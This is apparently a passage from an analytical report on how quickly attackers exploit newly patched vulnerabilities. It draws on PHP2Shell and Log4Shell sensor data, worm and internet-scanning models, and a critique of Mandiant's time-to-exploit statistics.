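Companies that run decoy servers gave several dates for the first attack. The table compares these dates with the time the first CVE record was published, which GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) lists as 13:48 UTC on 21 October.

| Observer | Earliest activity (UTC) | Relative to the CVE record |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17 October | about 4 days before |
| OffSeq, uncertain match | 20 October, 21:57 | 16 hours before |
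| GreyNoise | 21 October, 08:36 | 5 hours before |
| OffSeq, clear match | 21 October, 16:21 | 2½ hours after |

These dates are compatible because each company saw only what reached its own decoys, and the earliest correct date is the best estimate. It is harder to decide which requests were PHP2Shell. OffSeq has two dates because it searched for two patterns. The requests of 20 October resembled one way of triggering the flaws but lacked the most distinctive element, which first appeared the next day. Fastly, which carries and filters web traffic, describes two look-alike campaigns that ran at the same time, and a company that mistook either for PHP2Shell would have had the wrong date.

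The sightings of 20 and 21 October are consistent with the leak. The label on the scanner that GreyNoise recorded at 08:36 included the nickname and part of the CVE number, so its operator had evidently heard about the vulnerability before the official announcement. Arghire (2026) also reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the patches came out.

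Amazon's sighting of 17 October is harder to explain. The request came through a commercial anonymisation network, and Riley reports that Amazon did not know how the sender had learned of the flaws or whether the attempt could have worked on a real system. PHP had reserved the two CVE numbers on 12 October, so some people already knew of the flaws legitimately, and one of them might have been testing. That is also the more likely explanation for the Log4Shell requests of 1 December. But a tester who had promised secrecy would have had little reason to send the attack to a stranger's server through an anonymising service, so in this case a leak to an attacker seems somewhat more likely. CISA counts an attempt on a decoy as exploitation, which makes the exploit window minus four days.

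#### From attempts to break-ins

According to Cloudflare figures that Riley quotes, the company saw thousands of exploit attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and more than a million by the end of the day.

Almost none of these attempts worked. On 22 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack, although Japanese banks had gone offline. (The BSI is Germany's federal cybersecurity office.) Defiant protects more than 5 million websites that run on WordPress, a publishing program written in PHP. It had blocked over 74,000 attempts and probes and had confirmed no compromises.

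The main obstacle was address space layout randomisation, a standard protection that places a program's data at unpredictable locations in memory. An attacker who corrupts memory usually has to know those locations. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) quotes Spencer McIntyre of VulnCheck as saying that many of the published exploits did not work and that others worked only in laboratory conditions. VulnCheck had built an exploit that bypassed the protection, with considerable effort, but did not disclose the method.

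Companies also meant different things by "exploitation". Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Expel, told Greig that some firms might be describing careful, targeted attacks while others were counting attempts with code that could not work. The evidence he had seen fitted the second description. Two firms had to withdraw claims of successful exploitation. On 22 October, Sophos corrected its report to describe a small number of failed attempts. Unit 42, the research group of the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks, had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but said on 25 October that it could not confirm the link.

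The first successful attacks that researchers could document were on decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 cases, known by 26 October, in which attackers ran commands on decoy servers belonging to Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi could match each incoming request to the program it started, which is direct evidence of exploitation, but the decoys were deliberately configured to make the attack easier. GreyNoise recorded its first successful attack at 05:14 UTC on 28 October, after more than 200,000 attempts on its sensors, and a second from the same address about 90 minutes later.

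#### The reported China-linked breach

Real victims may have come earlier. At the end of October the Israeli security firm Dream published an account of a campaign against firewalls that contain a copy of PHP. Dream did not name the manufacturer, but Jones (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*, identified it. Dream had recovered the attacker's own scripts and logs, which allowed it to retrace the selection of targets:

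1. The attacker used a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet.
2. About 5,000 of them replied with their software version.
3. The attacker kept those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version, which left 240.
4. An automated program attacked the 240 and took control of roughly one in ten.

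By itself, PHP2Shell gave the attacker limited rights on each device, so the program combined it with a Linux flaw, CVE-2026-46300, to gain full control. Accounts of the results differ slightly. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports 24 compromised firewalls, two of them in an environment tied to the US government, and dates most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 servers, three of them government-affiliated, and says the activity was observed on 25 October. On the devices without government links, the attacker apparently only left a way back in.

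The evidence that the attacker took over firewalls is fairly good, because the recovered logs record the program checking that it had full control. Dream is less certain about what followed. It reports stolen passwords and a full list of the organisation's users, but could not establish the extent of the breach. The attribution to China relies on the material's language and the use of Chinese tools and AI models, which other people can use too. CISA declined to comment.

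The attacker also had help from AI, though how much is unclear. The Hacker News reports that the attacker's machines had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and an AI-based attack program connected to the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Dream thought AI had probably helped write nearly 40 scripts, judging by their style. The exploit was private, built for this particular firewall, and in use two or three days after PHP's fix. That would be very fast for a flaw of this type if work began on 21 October, but it may have begun earlier, since someone had tried an attack on 17 October.

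The owners of these firewalls also could not have installed the fix on 21 October. The devices ran PHP 8.0.30, and OffSeq lists only corrected source code for that branch, not a finished release. Owners would have had to wait for the manufacturer to build the correction into the firewall's software, as Log4j's users had waited for their suppliers.

#### Late October and after

Mass exploitation had still not begun by the end of the month. On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its catalog and gave federal agencies until 29 October to patch. The same day, Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr told SC Media UK that the answer to whether attackers had a reliable, indiscriminate exploit was "a firm 'No.'" Greig's only update by 29 October was that GreyNoise had raised its count of successes to at least six.

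There were reasons to expect worse. SC Media UK reports that the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab's decoys received over 5,100 requests in one hour on the morning of 26 October, the most in any hour of the event, and that more of the senders were now delivering actual code. The security firm Trail of Bits had an unpublished exploit that, according to its chief executive, worked against ordinary server configurations. Attackers had been scanning for vulnerable servers, so anyone who obtained such an exploit could start with a list of targets. That list would have been long, since Censys, a company that maps the internet, counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions on 22 October and about 1 million on fixed ones.

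November seems to have passed without the disaster. On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which would be an odd question if criminals had broken into thousands of servers the month before. This evidence is indirect, and it does not rule out quiet intrusions like the one Dream described.

PHP2Shell's interval is therefore minus four days if measured to the first attempt, plus two to the first reported break-ins, and plus seven to the first success on GreyNoise's decoys. Log4Shell went from its public leak to botnet infections in about two days. The two cases differ mainly because an attacker could exploit Log4j with a line of text, while PHP2Shell required separate work for each type of target.

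### Whether the window shrank

That difference also explains much of the drop in the medians. All seven cases up to 2008 involved memory corruption, for which the attacker has to write delicate code that may crash the target. Five of the seven cases since 2014 (Shellshock, Drupal, Struts, Log4Shell and React2Shell) involved programs that treated a visitor's input as instructions, which is usually far easier to exploit. The other two were memory flaws. WannaCry came 59 days after its fix, a longer gap than for any of the early worms except Slammer, and PHP2Shell had not led to mass exploitation after eight days. The table therefore shows no sign that mass exploitation of memory flaws sped up.

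Mass exploitation of the easier flaws began within two days in every case, but there is no trend from 2014 to 2025, and the fastest case, Drupal, is the second oldest. The table includes no such flaws from before 2014, so it cannot show when exploitation became this fast. Two earlier cases offer limited evidence. Widespread intrusions through phf began in 1996, six months after disclosure, and the Santy worm attacked the forum software phpBB in December 2004, about a month after the fix. If those delays were typical of their time, the window for easily exploited web software shrank from months or weeks to hours between about 2004 and 2014, well before AI could write exploits.

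Fast cases became more common among famous ones. None of the first seven reached mass exploitation within two days of the fix, and five of the last seven did. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time in two random samples, but these samples are not random. Early worms made the list because they spread widely, however long they took to appear. Recent flaws become famous partly because attackers exploit them quickly, so the recent cases would show short gaps even if attackers were no faster to exploit the typical vulnerability than before.

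Slower cases are easy to find among less famous flaws. Drupal had another critical flaw in 2018, and widespread attacks began about 15 days after the fix, when researchers published an explanation and working code. Akamai, which carries and protects web traffic, describes a similar delay for SessionReaper, a flaw in the online shop software Magento. Adobe released an emergency patch on 9 September 2025, and activity rose sharply only after a proof of concept appeared 43 days later, on 22 October.

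Two fast cases in 2026 fit the pattern that Drupal set in 2014. In April cPanel, which makes software for managing web servers, released a patched version about four hours after its first advisory. rfxn, a developer of server security tools, worked out the flaw from the patch the same evening. A public proof of concept followed 27 hours after the advisory, and by rfxn's account hosting companies had only those 27 hours before widespread attacks. The security firm ELLIO puts the time from patch to mass exploitation of wp2shell, a flaw in WordPress, at under 48 hours.

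The column for first exploitation also shows a drop, from a median of 15 days to zero, but it is less reliable. In 2026 several companies searched their decoys' records for PHP2Shell, and one found a single request from four days before the fix. Few people ran decoys in 2002, so a single early attempt on SQL Server would almost certainly have gone unnoticed. The dates of mass exploitation are less affected, because nobody could have missed Code Red or Slammer.

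Even when the window is very short, organizations that miss it often still have time to patch before they are breached. Attackers were using the Struts flaw by the day after its fix in March 2017, but the intruders who stole about 147 million people's records from the credit bureau Equifax did not enter until 13 May, 67 days after the fix. Equifax would have been safe from them if it had patched within two months.

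## Mass scanning as seen by sensors on the internet

Equifax had 67 days to patch because its intruders took that long to reach it. An attack on an organisation requires someone to write an exploit and someone to deliver it to the organisation's machines. Only one person needs the skill to write the exploit. Delivering it takes little skill, but there may be millions of machines to find. Worms had cut delivery time to minutes by 2003, and since 2013 free software has let anyone with one ordinary server scan the whole internet in under an hour.

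### Worms: from hours to minutes

A worm copies itself from machine to machine, so each victim becomes another attacker. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled this growth with data from Code Red. Let *a* be the fraction of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of others that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, more and more of the machines it finds already have it, so each copy's rate falls to *K*(1 − *a*), and

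*da/dt* = *K a* (1 − *a*)

Infections grow exponentially at first and level off when few vulnerable machines are left to infect. The rate *K* is the number of addresses a copy tries in an hour, multiplied by the chance that a random address belongs to a vulnerable machine. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that tried 10 addresses a second, with 300,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, so *K* was 10 × 3,600 × 300,000 ÷ 4.3 billion, or about 2.5 an hour. They got 2.6 by fitting the curve to their simulation.

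Because *K* depends on the number of vulnerable machines, a worm's speed also indicates how many owners have patched. Code Red's *K* was about 1.8 on 19 July 2001, and about 0.7 when the same code resumed spreading on 1 August. The number of vulnerable machines had therefore fallen by roughly 60% in under two weeks. The fix had been available for a month before the first outbreak, so many of these owners patched only after the attack.

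A worm that picks addresses at random spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines. Its author could avoid this delay by preparing a list of likely targets, which each copy would share with the next. Staniford and colleagues simulated a worm that tried 100 addresses a second and started with a list of 10,000 targets. It infected almost all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. A list of all 12.6 million web servers then on the internet would have filled 48 megabytes. The researchers argued that a worm with such a list could infect nearly every vulnerable server in under 30 seconds. An attacker could compile the list before knowing of any flaw, and few people would notice the scanning, since scans were already so common that most administrators ignored them.

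In January 2003 Slammer came close to these speeds without a list. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. After three minutes the worm was trying 55 million addresses a second, and within ten minutes it had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines.

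Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply before it could attack. Slammer fit in a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The fastest machine that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 copies a second. The worm's growth slowed when the copies began to clog the networks.

Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, but the worm had infected almost every machine it could long before even the earliest filters were in place, so only owners who had acted beforehand were safe. The fix had come out 185 days before the outbreak stopped growing, and the worm spread in about the last ten minutes of that period.

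### Scanning the internet from one server

Researchers surveying the internet could not use hijacked machines as a worm does, and their usual tools were slow. A 2010 survey of secure web servers took three months on three computers, and one in 2011 took 25 hours on 25 rented machines. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) described a free scanner that could find the machines that respond, the first step of such a survey, in 44 minutes on one server with a standard office connection.

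ZMap is fast because it stores almost no data as it scans. It sends one packet to each address without waiting for a reply. To get the next address, it multiplies the last one by a fixed number and takes the remainder after dividing by a prime slightly larger than 2³². This visits every address exactly once in a shuffled order, so ZMap needs no list of the addresses it has tried. Each packet also carries a code computed from the address, which ZMap uses to recognise genuine replies.

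IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) addresses, of which about 3.7 billion remain after subtracting reserved ranges. ZMap can send 1.4 million packets a second:

3,700,000,000 ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ 2,640 seconds ≈ 44 minutes

One packet per address was enough to find about 98% of listening machines. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues had estimated that a full scan would take two hours over a much more expensive connection, and considered such a scan easily within the resources of a state.

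Durumeric and colleagues also used ZMap to measure how many devices were exposed to a new vulnerability. On 29 January 2013 the security researcher HD Moore disclosed flaws in UPnP, software that helps devices such as home routers find one another. The team wrote a UPnP probe for ZMap in about four hours. On 11 February they scanned the whole internet in under two hours and found 3.4 million devices that were still vulnerable. A single packet could take over such a device, so an attacker with a working exploit could have infected all of them in about the same time.

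Defenders adopted ZMap more visibly than attackers did. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) found that in early 2024 ZMap sent 35% of the packets in internet-wide scans over TCP, the protocol that web servers use. The true share may be higher, because users can remove the mark that identifies ZMap's packets. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers, but variants of the Mirai and Medusa botnets also adopted the tool between 2021 and 2023.

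ZMap may have contributed to the fast web attacks that began with Drupal in 2014, but it cannot explain later changes in the exploit window. A faster connection that cut a scan from 44 minutes to four would make little difference to an organisation that needs days to patch.

### What an index of exposed products saves

A ZMap scan shows only that something answered at one port, a numbered entry point on a machine. It does not identify the product, and services often use unexpected ports. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of web services use port 80, the standard one. At 44 minutes per port, a single server would take about five and a half years to scan all 65,536 ports on every address, and it would still have to identify the software running on each machine.

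Shodan and Censys are search engines for internet-connected devices. They scan continuously and identify the products that respond. An attacker with an exploit for one product can get a list of targets from a search, as the attacker in the PHP2Shell firewall campaign did. The search leaves no trace at the targets, so their owners see nothing unusual until the attack.

*Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues, 2023) examined traffic to decoys at five cloud providers in 23 countries to study how attackers choose targets. Addresses where Shodan or Censys had once listed a service received seven times as many exploits as addresses without such a history. Cloud providers reuse addresses, so a new customer can receive more attacks because of a service that a previous customer ran.

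An index such as Shodan was less useful for finding machines vulnerable to Log4Shell. It can list machines running a product such as VMware Horizon, but not every machine whose software includes Log4j, so attackers had to send the attack text everywhere and see which machines responded.

A botnet's operator already has machines to scan from, servers that distribute malware and a way to make money from each victim, so only has to add a module for each new exploit. For Log4Shell, part of that module already existed. APNIC's *Log4Shell through the scope of a reactive network telescope* (2022) explains that many attackers seem to have used the same freely available attack server, which was older than Log4Shell. Between 93% and 96% of the attack messages that used the most common method pointed to that server's default port, which is otherwise unusual.

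### How telescopes and honeypots work

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses. No one has a legitimate reason to contact them, so whatever arrives comes from scanners, worms or mistakes. A passive telescope records only the first packet, which for most services is a request to open a connection. Any attack would come in a later message, which the sender never sends because it gets no reply. A reactive telescope accepts the connection, records the next message and sends nothing further.

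A honeypot imitates a real service and can record more steps of an attack. But honeypots are harder to run on a large scale, and attackers can learn to recognise them (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026, *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope*).

How soon a telescope detects a scanner depends on the telescope's size and the scanner's speed. If the scanner tries *r* random addresses a second and the telescope has *m* addresses, the average wait for the first packet is 3.7 billion ÷ (*m* × *r*) seconds. For a telescope with 256 addresses, the wait is about 10 seconds if the scanner runs ZMap at full speed, but 17 days if it tries only 10 addresses a second. A telescope can therefore first detect scanning well after it began, especially when only a few slow machines are scanning.

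Telescopes may also miss scanners that choose their targets. Izhikevich and colleagues compared their decoys with a telescope of 475,000 addresses and found that attackers who target cloud services often avoid networks that have no real services.

### When sensors first saw Log4Shell

When Log4Shell became public, Hiesgen and colleagues had reactive telescopes at four sites, one in the United States and three in the EU, each with 256 addresses. The first attack text reached the US site at 23:00 UTC on 9 December, from a machine in a British network that GreyNoise classified as malicious. The EU sites recorded nothing until 15:00 the next day, when the first attack text came from BinaryEdge, a company that maps exposed systems for defenders. Over two months, the four sites recorded 2,023 source addresses, only 384 of which appeared on both continents.

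Another kind of evidence came from DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. A vulnerable server often had to look up the attacker's machine by name, and some lookups contained the attack text itself. Many of these lookups came from inside organisations, where a telescope cannot detect anything. Burton, Kim and colleagues at Infoblox, which runs DNS services for businesses, searched about two years of DNS records and compared them with worldwide data from another company, Farsight Security. The earliest large-scale attacks began at about 17:30 UTC on 9 December and came from botnets that mine cryptocurrency.

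The table compares these sightings with Cloudflare's first recorded attempt on 9 December. "The tweet" is the one posted at 14:25 that day, and "the release" is when Log4j 2.15.0 appeared on Apache's server, by 00:55 on 10 December.

| Source of evidence | First seen (UTC) | After the tweet | Relative to the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 9 December, 14:34 | 9 minutes | 10 hours before |
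| DNS records (large-scale attacks) | 9 December, about 17:30 | 3 hours | 7 hours before |
| US telescope | 9 December, 23:00 | 9 hours | 2 hours before |
| EU telescopes | 10 December, 15:00 | 25 hours | 14 hours after |

Based on the EU data alone, defenders would appear to have had 14 hours to patch before the first attack, while the US data, from identical software, would have given minus two hours. Since this happened with a flaw that attackers were using worldwide, errors of a day are probably common in datasets that rely on one network of sensors.

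Botnets were attacking within about three hours of the tweet, although the first reports of them spreading through the flaw came on 11 December. Burton and colleagues suspect that the operators of one mining botnet knew of the flaw even earlier, because two of its domains went quiet for several hours on 9 December, starting before the tweet. Infoblox's account puts the tweet at about 07:00 UTC, but the tweet's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, gives 14:25. The later time means that other mining domains that went quiet from about 09:00 also did so before the tweet. Several operators may have had advance notice, but the pauses are weak evidence because operators could have taken their botnets offline for many other reasons.

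The DNS records also contain a few lookups from between 30 November and 9 December that look like successful exploitation. Burton and colleagues attribute them to bug bounty hunters, people who report flaws to companies for a reward. In the one case they describe in detail, the researchers could not confirm that the hunter was using Log4Shell. Any hunters who were using it are another possible source of the unexplained requests that Cloudflare recorded on 1 December. Burton and colleagues found no sign of exploitation before 30 November.

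### What the later traffic measured

Log4Shell traffic at the telescopes peaked about a week after disclosure. Researchers and security companies scanned early but soon lost interest, while malicious sources continued into January. By then the EU sites were receiving about 100 attack messages a day and the US site up to 2,000.

Two addresses at the same hosting company sent about 60% of all the Log4Shell messages that the US site received. One of them, in Russia, sent 80% of the messages during the peak on 19 and 20 December, when the site recorded more than 40,000 a day. The other sent most of the messages in another peak two days later. In Europe, all Russian sources together sent about 5% of the messages. Hiesgen and colleagues could not determine whether the second machine belonged to an attacker. Its messages collected information about each system but did not clearly try to run code.

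Log4Shell lookups by Infoblox's customers peaked on 25 December. Most came from Nessus, a commercial tool that companies use to check their own systems. By March 2022, almost all the Log4Shell activity in Infoblox's networks was internal testing of this sort. Counting every lookup as an attack would make the December testing look like the peak of the attacks.

The longest record comes from India, where Singh and colleagues ran a reactive telescope with 209 addresses. From December 2021 to October 2025, it received 704,407 connections that carried Log4Shell attacks, from 5,404 source addresses. The busiest year was 2023, more than a year after disclosure, but six addresses in Poland sent 95% of that year's roughly 404,000 connections, which was more than half of the four-year total. Almost 99% of the connections in 2025 came from 24 addresses in Germany.

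A few operators were probably running the same sweep over and over. This explanation is simpler than Singh and colleagues' conclusion that attackers moved from opportunistic mass scanning to more targeted probing, and it fits their data better. Their telescope hosts no services to target, and the Polish machines spread their attempts fairly evenly across its addresses. The number of source addresses is a better guide to how many people were still interested, and it grew at a steady rate throughout the four years.

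About 93% of the messages contained commands or instructions to download a program, so most senders were doing more than checking for the flaw. This supports the Cyber Safety Review Board's prediction that Log4Shell would remain in use for years, but it does not show how many vulnerable systems were left to attack.

### How soon a new server is attacked

A new server starts receiving this background traffic almost at once. AWS's *Real-time malware defense*, a blog post from late 2025, reports that attackers discover new sensors in MadPot, Amazon's network of honeypots, within 90 seconds and start trying to exploit exposed systems within three minutes. MadPot records more than 750 million interactions a day.

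The post promotes a firewall service and gives no range or method for these figures, but they are plausible. A scanner that covers the internet in 44 minutes takes 22 minutes on average to reach a given address. If 30 such scanners ran independently, the first would arrive after about 85 seconds on average.

The three-minute figure measures how soon attackers try existing exploits on a newly connected system, not how soon they exploit a new vulnerability. AWS lists dozens of flaws, dating from 2017 to 2025, that attackers tried to exploit on MadPot over 90 days. They include Log4Shell, which had been fixed four years earlier. An administrator who connects an old, unpatched system to the internet and plans to update it that afternoon may be too late.

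### Attacks that sensors misread or miss

Researchers and criminals can send the same Log4Shell text, and the only difference may be what the machine that receives the response does with it. Even GreyNoise, which specialises in identifying scanners, classified 78% of the scanning addresses it encountered in 2022 as "unknown", according to Izhikevich and colleagues.

Scans by well-known companies can look like attacks. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (2024) used honeypots to record how four device search engines, including Shodan and Censys, behave. The companies said they requested only front pages and similar public files, but the honeypots recorded requests for private data and attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. Shodan alone tried 25 sensitive locations on imitation internet cameras. A dataset that treats every such request as an attack could record a search engine's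 visit as the first exploitation of a vulnerability.

Sensors count exploit attempts, and very few of these may succeed, as with PHP2Shell. Hiesgen and colleagues could not measure a success rate for Log4Shell because their telescopes ran no software that an attacker could break into.

Sensors are most likely to miss the early, selective attacks that determine the true length of the exploit window. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite Bilge and Dumitraş's finding that attacks on some zero-days increased as much as 100,000-fold after disclosure, so there may be very few to detect before then. If an attacker tried 1,000 addresses at random, the chance of reaching a particular network telescope with 256 addresses would be about 1 in 14,000.

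## Yearly statistics on time to exploit, and why they disagree

Firms that investigate break-ins find some of the selective attacks that sensors miss. One of them, Mandiant, owned by Google since 2022, publishes the best-known figure for the speed of attackers. This figure, the mean time to exploit, fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. Much of that fall probably comes from changes in which flaws Mandiant counted and how. Other organisations' medians for recent years range from 5 to 298 days, and by one measure, the share of flaws exploited by the day of publication, attackers appear to have become slower.

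### Mandiant's series

Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* reports Mandiant's mean times to exploit up to 2022. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives the 2023 figure, and its *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the last two.

| Period | Mean time to exploit | Flaws in the sample | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
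| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | 61% |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
| 2024 | −1 day | – | – |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | – | – |

Mandiant measures the exploit window, *E* − *F*, from the patch's release to the first reported exploitation. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020) used this measure for the 2018–19 flaws in *Think Fast* and accepted only exploitation reports with a specific date. In the 2023 edition, when a source gave only an approximate date such as "mid-July", Mandiant assumed the latest plausible day. Mandiant calls the estimates in both editions conservative because the first attacks probably happened earlier.

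News reports often describe the series as the time from disclosure, but it counts from the patch. In the 2018–19 sample, the patch came about nine days after disclosure on average. That gap is larger than the six-day fall in the series from 5 days in 2023 to minus 1 in 2024, so comparing a figure counted from disclosure with one counted from the patch can suggest a trend where there is none.

#### Old flaws and outliers

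Metrick and colleagues included flaws that attackers exploited, or that received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019, so some were very old. CVE-2010-1871 has a number from 2010, but its first observed exploitation was in 2019. If its patch also dates from 2010, the gap was at least eight years, which alone adds at least 48 days to the mean of a sample of 60.

The later editions covered only flaws disclosed in the period under study. When the 2023 edition came out in October 2024, none of its flaws had been public for more than about 22 months, so the 2023 mean could not include a case as slow as CVE-2010-1871. Slow cases still had a large effect on the 2021–22 mean. Attackers first exploited 23 of the 246 flaws more than six months after the fix, and those 23 contributed at least 17 of the 32 days in the mean.

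For 2023, Mandiant also removed 15 outliers. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, the mean was 47 days with them included, instead of 5. That is longer than the mean for either preceding period. Duo's account of the 2021–22 edition describes an adjustment for unpatched flaws but no removal of outliers. If Mandiant removed none that time, the drop from 32 days to 5 comes entirely from a change of method.

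#### Whether zero-days count as negative

Duo's account shows that Mandiant included zero-days in its 2021–22 mean as negative exploit windows. Seven of the flaws still had no patch, so Mandiant treated each as if it had been patched at the end of its year. Without this cap, the patch dates would have been later and the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. Later patch dates can lower the mean only if zero-days count as negative numbers.

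The 2023 figures do not fit that rule. Removing 15 flaws lowered the mean from 47 days to 5, so those flaws must have totalled about 5,900 days, or 390 each. Yet CPO Magazine reports that attackers took more than six months to exploit only two of the 2023 n-days. Even if those two went unexploited from January 2023 until October 2024, and the other 13 outliers for just under six months, the total would be only about 3,700 days. Unless one of the two reports is wrong, some of the outliers were therefore probably zero-days that Mandiant had entered as positive numbers. The means for 2024 and 2025 are negative, so some of the values for those years must be negative too. The series may thus have twice changed its treatment of zero-days, which make up most of the sample.

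### How a mean can fall although no attacker is faster

Even with a consistent method, a single mean for zero-days and n-days is hard to interpret. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy object to combining the two, because the intervals have opposite signs, and report them separately.

Suppose that attackers always exploit n-days 10 days after the patch and zero-days 20 days before it. If *p* is the share of zero-days, the mean is

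10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

With 30% zero-days, the mean time to exploit is plus 1 day. With 60%, it is minus 8 days. Attackers are no quicker with either kind of flaw in the second case, and an organisation that installs every patch within nine days avoids the same n-day attacks in both. It is worse off only because more of the attacks use zero-days, which patching can't prevent.

The mean also depends on how quickly developers fix zero-days. If they took 40 days instead of 20 to fix each one, the mean in the 60% case would drop from minus 8 days to minus 20, which could be misread as attackers speeding up. In 2021–22 developers patched 101 of Mandiant's 153 zero-days within a week of the first known attack, so a few slow fixes can lower the mean considerably.

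Better investigation also lowers the mean, because finding an earlier attack moves the date of first exploitation back. The 18 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitraş identified in 2012 had been in use for between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, with an average of 312 days. Mandiant's five-day mean for 2023 covers 123 flaws. Adding 18 flaws like those from 2012, with patches released at disclosure, would have lowered it to about minus 35 days. Long negative windows existed well before the mean turned negative in 2024, but the sample rarely included them.

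If zero-days were exploited 20 days before the patch on average throughout, the changing mix of zero-days and n-days explains less than half of the fall in Mandiant's average. The zero-day share rose only from 58% in 2018–19 to 70% in 2023. The 2018–19 mean of 63 days implies that n-days were then exploited about 178 days after the patch on average. Raising the zero-day share to 70% would by itself lower the mean to 39 days, a fall of 24 days out of the total 58. The rest would come from the outliers, the old flaws and any real change in attackers' speed.

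#### N-days on their own

To look for a real change, it helps to leave out zero-days and measure the share of n-days that attackers exploited within a month of the patch. This share hardly depends on outliers or on whether Mandiant records zero-day times as negative. The counts below follow from the figures in the three editions.

| Period | N-days in the sample | Exploited within a month | Share |
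|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 25 | 16 | 64% |
| 2021–22 | 93 | 29 | 31% |
| 2023 | 41 | 23 | 56% |

The share halved and then recovered, while the mean fell throughout. The 2018–19 share is based on only 25 n-days, so its true value could be anywhere from about 45% to 80%, and exploitation in 2023 may have been a little faster or slower than five years earlier.

Charrier and Semrau, who wrote the 2021–22 edition, describe the time to exploit as consistently trending downward, but also write that n-day timelines "may have grown slightly". Attackers had exploited 41% of n-days within weeks in 2020 and early 2021, but took two months to reach 44% in 2021–22.

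The speed-up from 2021–22 to 2023 looks real. The share of n-days that waited more than six months fell from 25% to 5%, and both editions came out about nine months after the end of the period they covered, so the slow cases had time to appear in each. CPO Magazine also reports that attackers exploited 12% of the 2023 n-days within a day and 29% within a week. (prog.world gives 5% for the first day, but five of 41 is 12%, so it has probably mistaken the count for a percentage.)

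The time to exploit varies widely even among n-days that look equally attractive to attackers. prog.world contrasts two flaws from 2023 that both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers exploited one, in the WordPress payment plugin WooPayments, the day after someone published an exploit. The other, in Fortinet network devices, had a public exploit for almost three months before the first known attack, apparently because a usable attack was much harder to build. A year with more flaws like the one in WooPayments would have a shorter average time to exploit even if attackers were no more skilled.

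#### The negative means of 2024 and 2025

Kutscher, in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the estimate of minus 7 days to mean that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That is true, but it was equally true in 2018–19, when 58% of the sample were zero-days even though the mean was plus 63 days.

The number of zero-days does not explain why the mean kept falling in 2024. SecurityWeek reports that Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks them, says the annual total has stayed between 60 and 100 for five years. The mean could fall alongside the number of zero-days because of quicker n-day attacks, longer zero-day campaigns, slower patches or another change in method, but the published means are not enough to tell which.

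### Other clocks and other samples

Three other sources measure from disclosure instead of from the patch. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, by VulnCheck's researcher Garrity, measures the time from a CVE record's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation. Rapid7, another security firm, measures the time from publication to a listing in CISA's catalog. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's study at CIRCL, dated November 2026, uses the earliest evidence of exploitation from many open sources.

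| Source | Clock stops at | Median |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, 2025 | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 120 days |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | Earliest evidence of exploitation | 80 days |
| Rapid7, latest figure in its 2026 report | CISA listing | 5 days |
| CIRCL | Earliest evidence, if after disclosure | 298 days |

These medians differ by a factor of 60 mainly because they come from different samples of flaws. CISA's catalog includes only some exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its own decoys in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of them were in the catalog. A prominent flaw in a widely used product tends to attract attackers, reporters and CISA in the same week, so a sample of such flaws has a short median. CIRCL's sources also list years-old flaws that someone has only recently noticed in use, and half of its intervals fall between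 28 days and 3.6 years.

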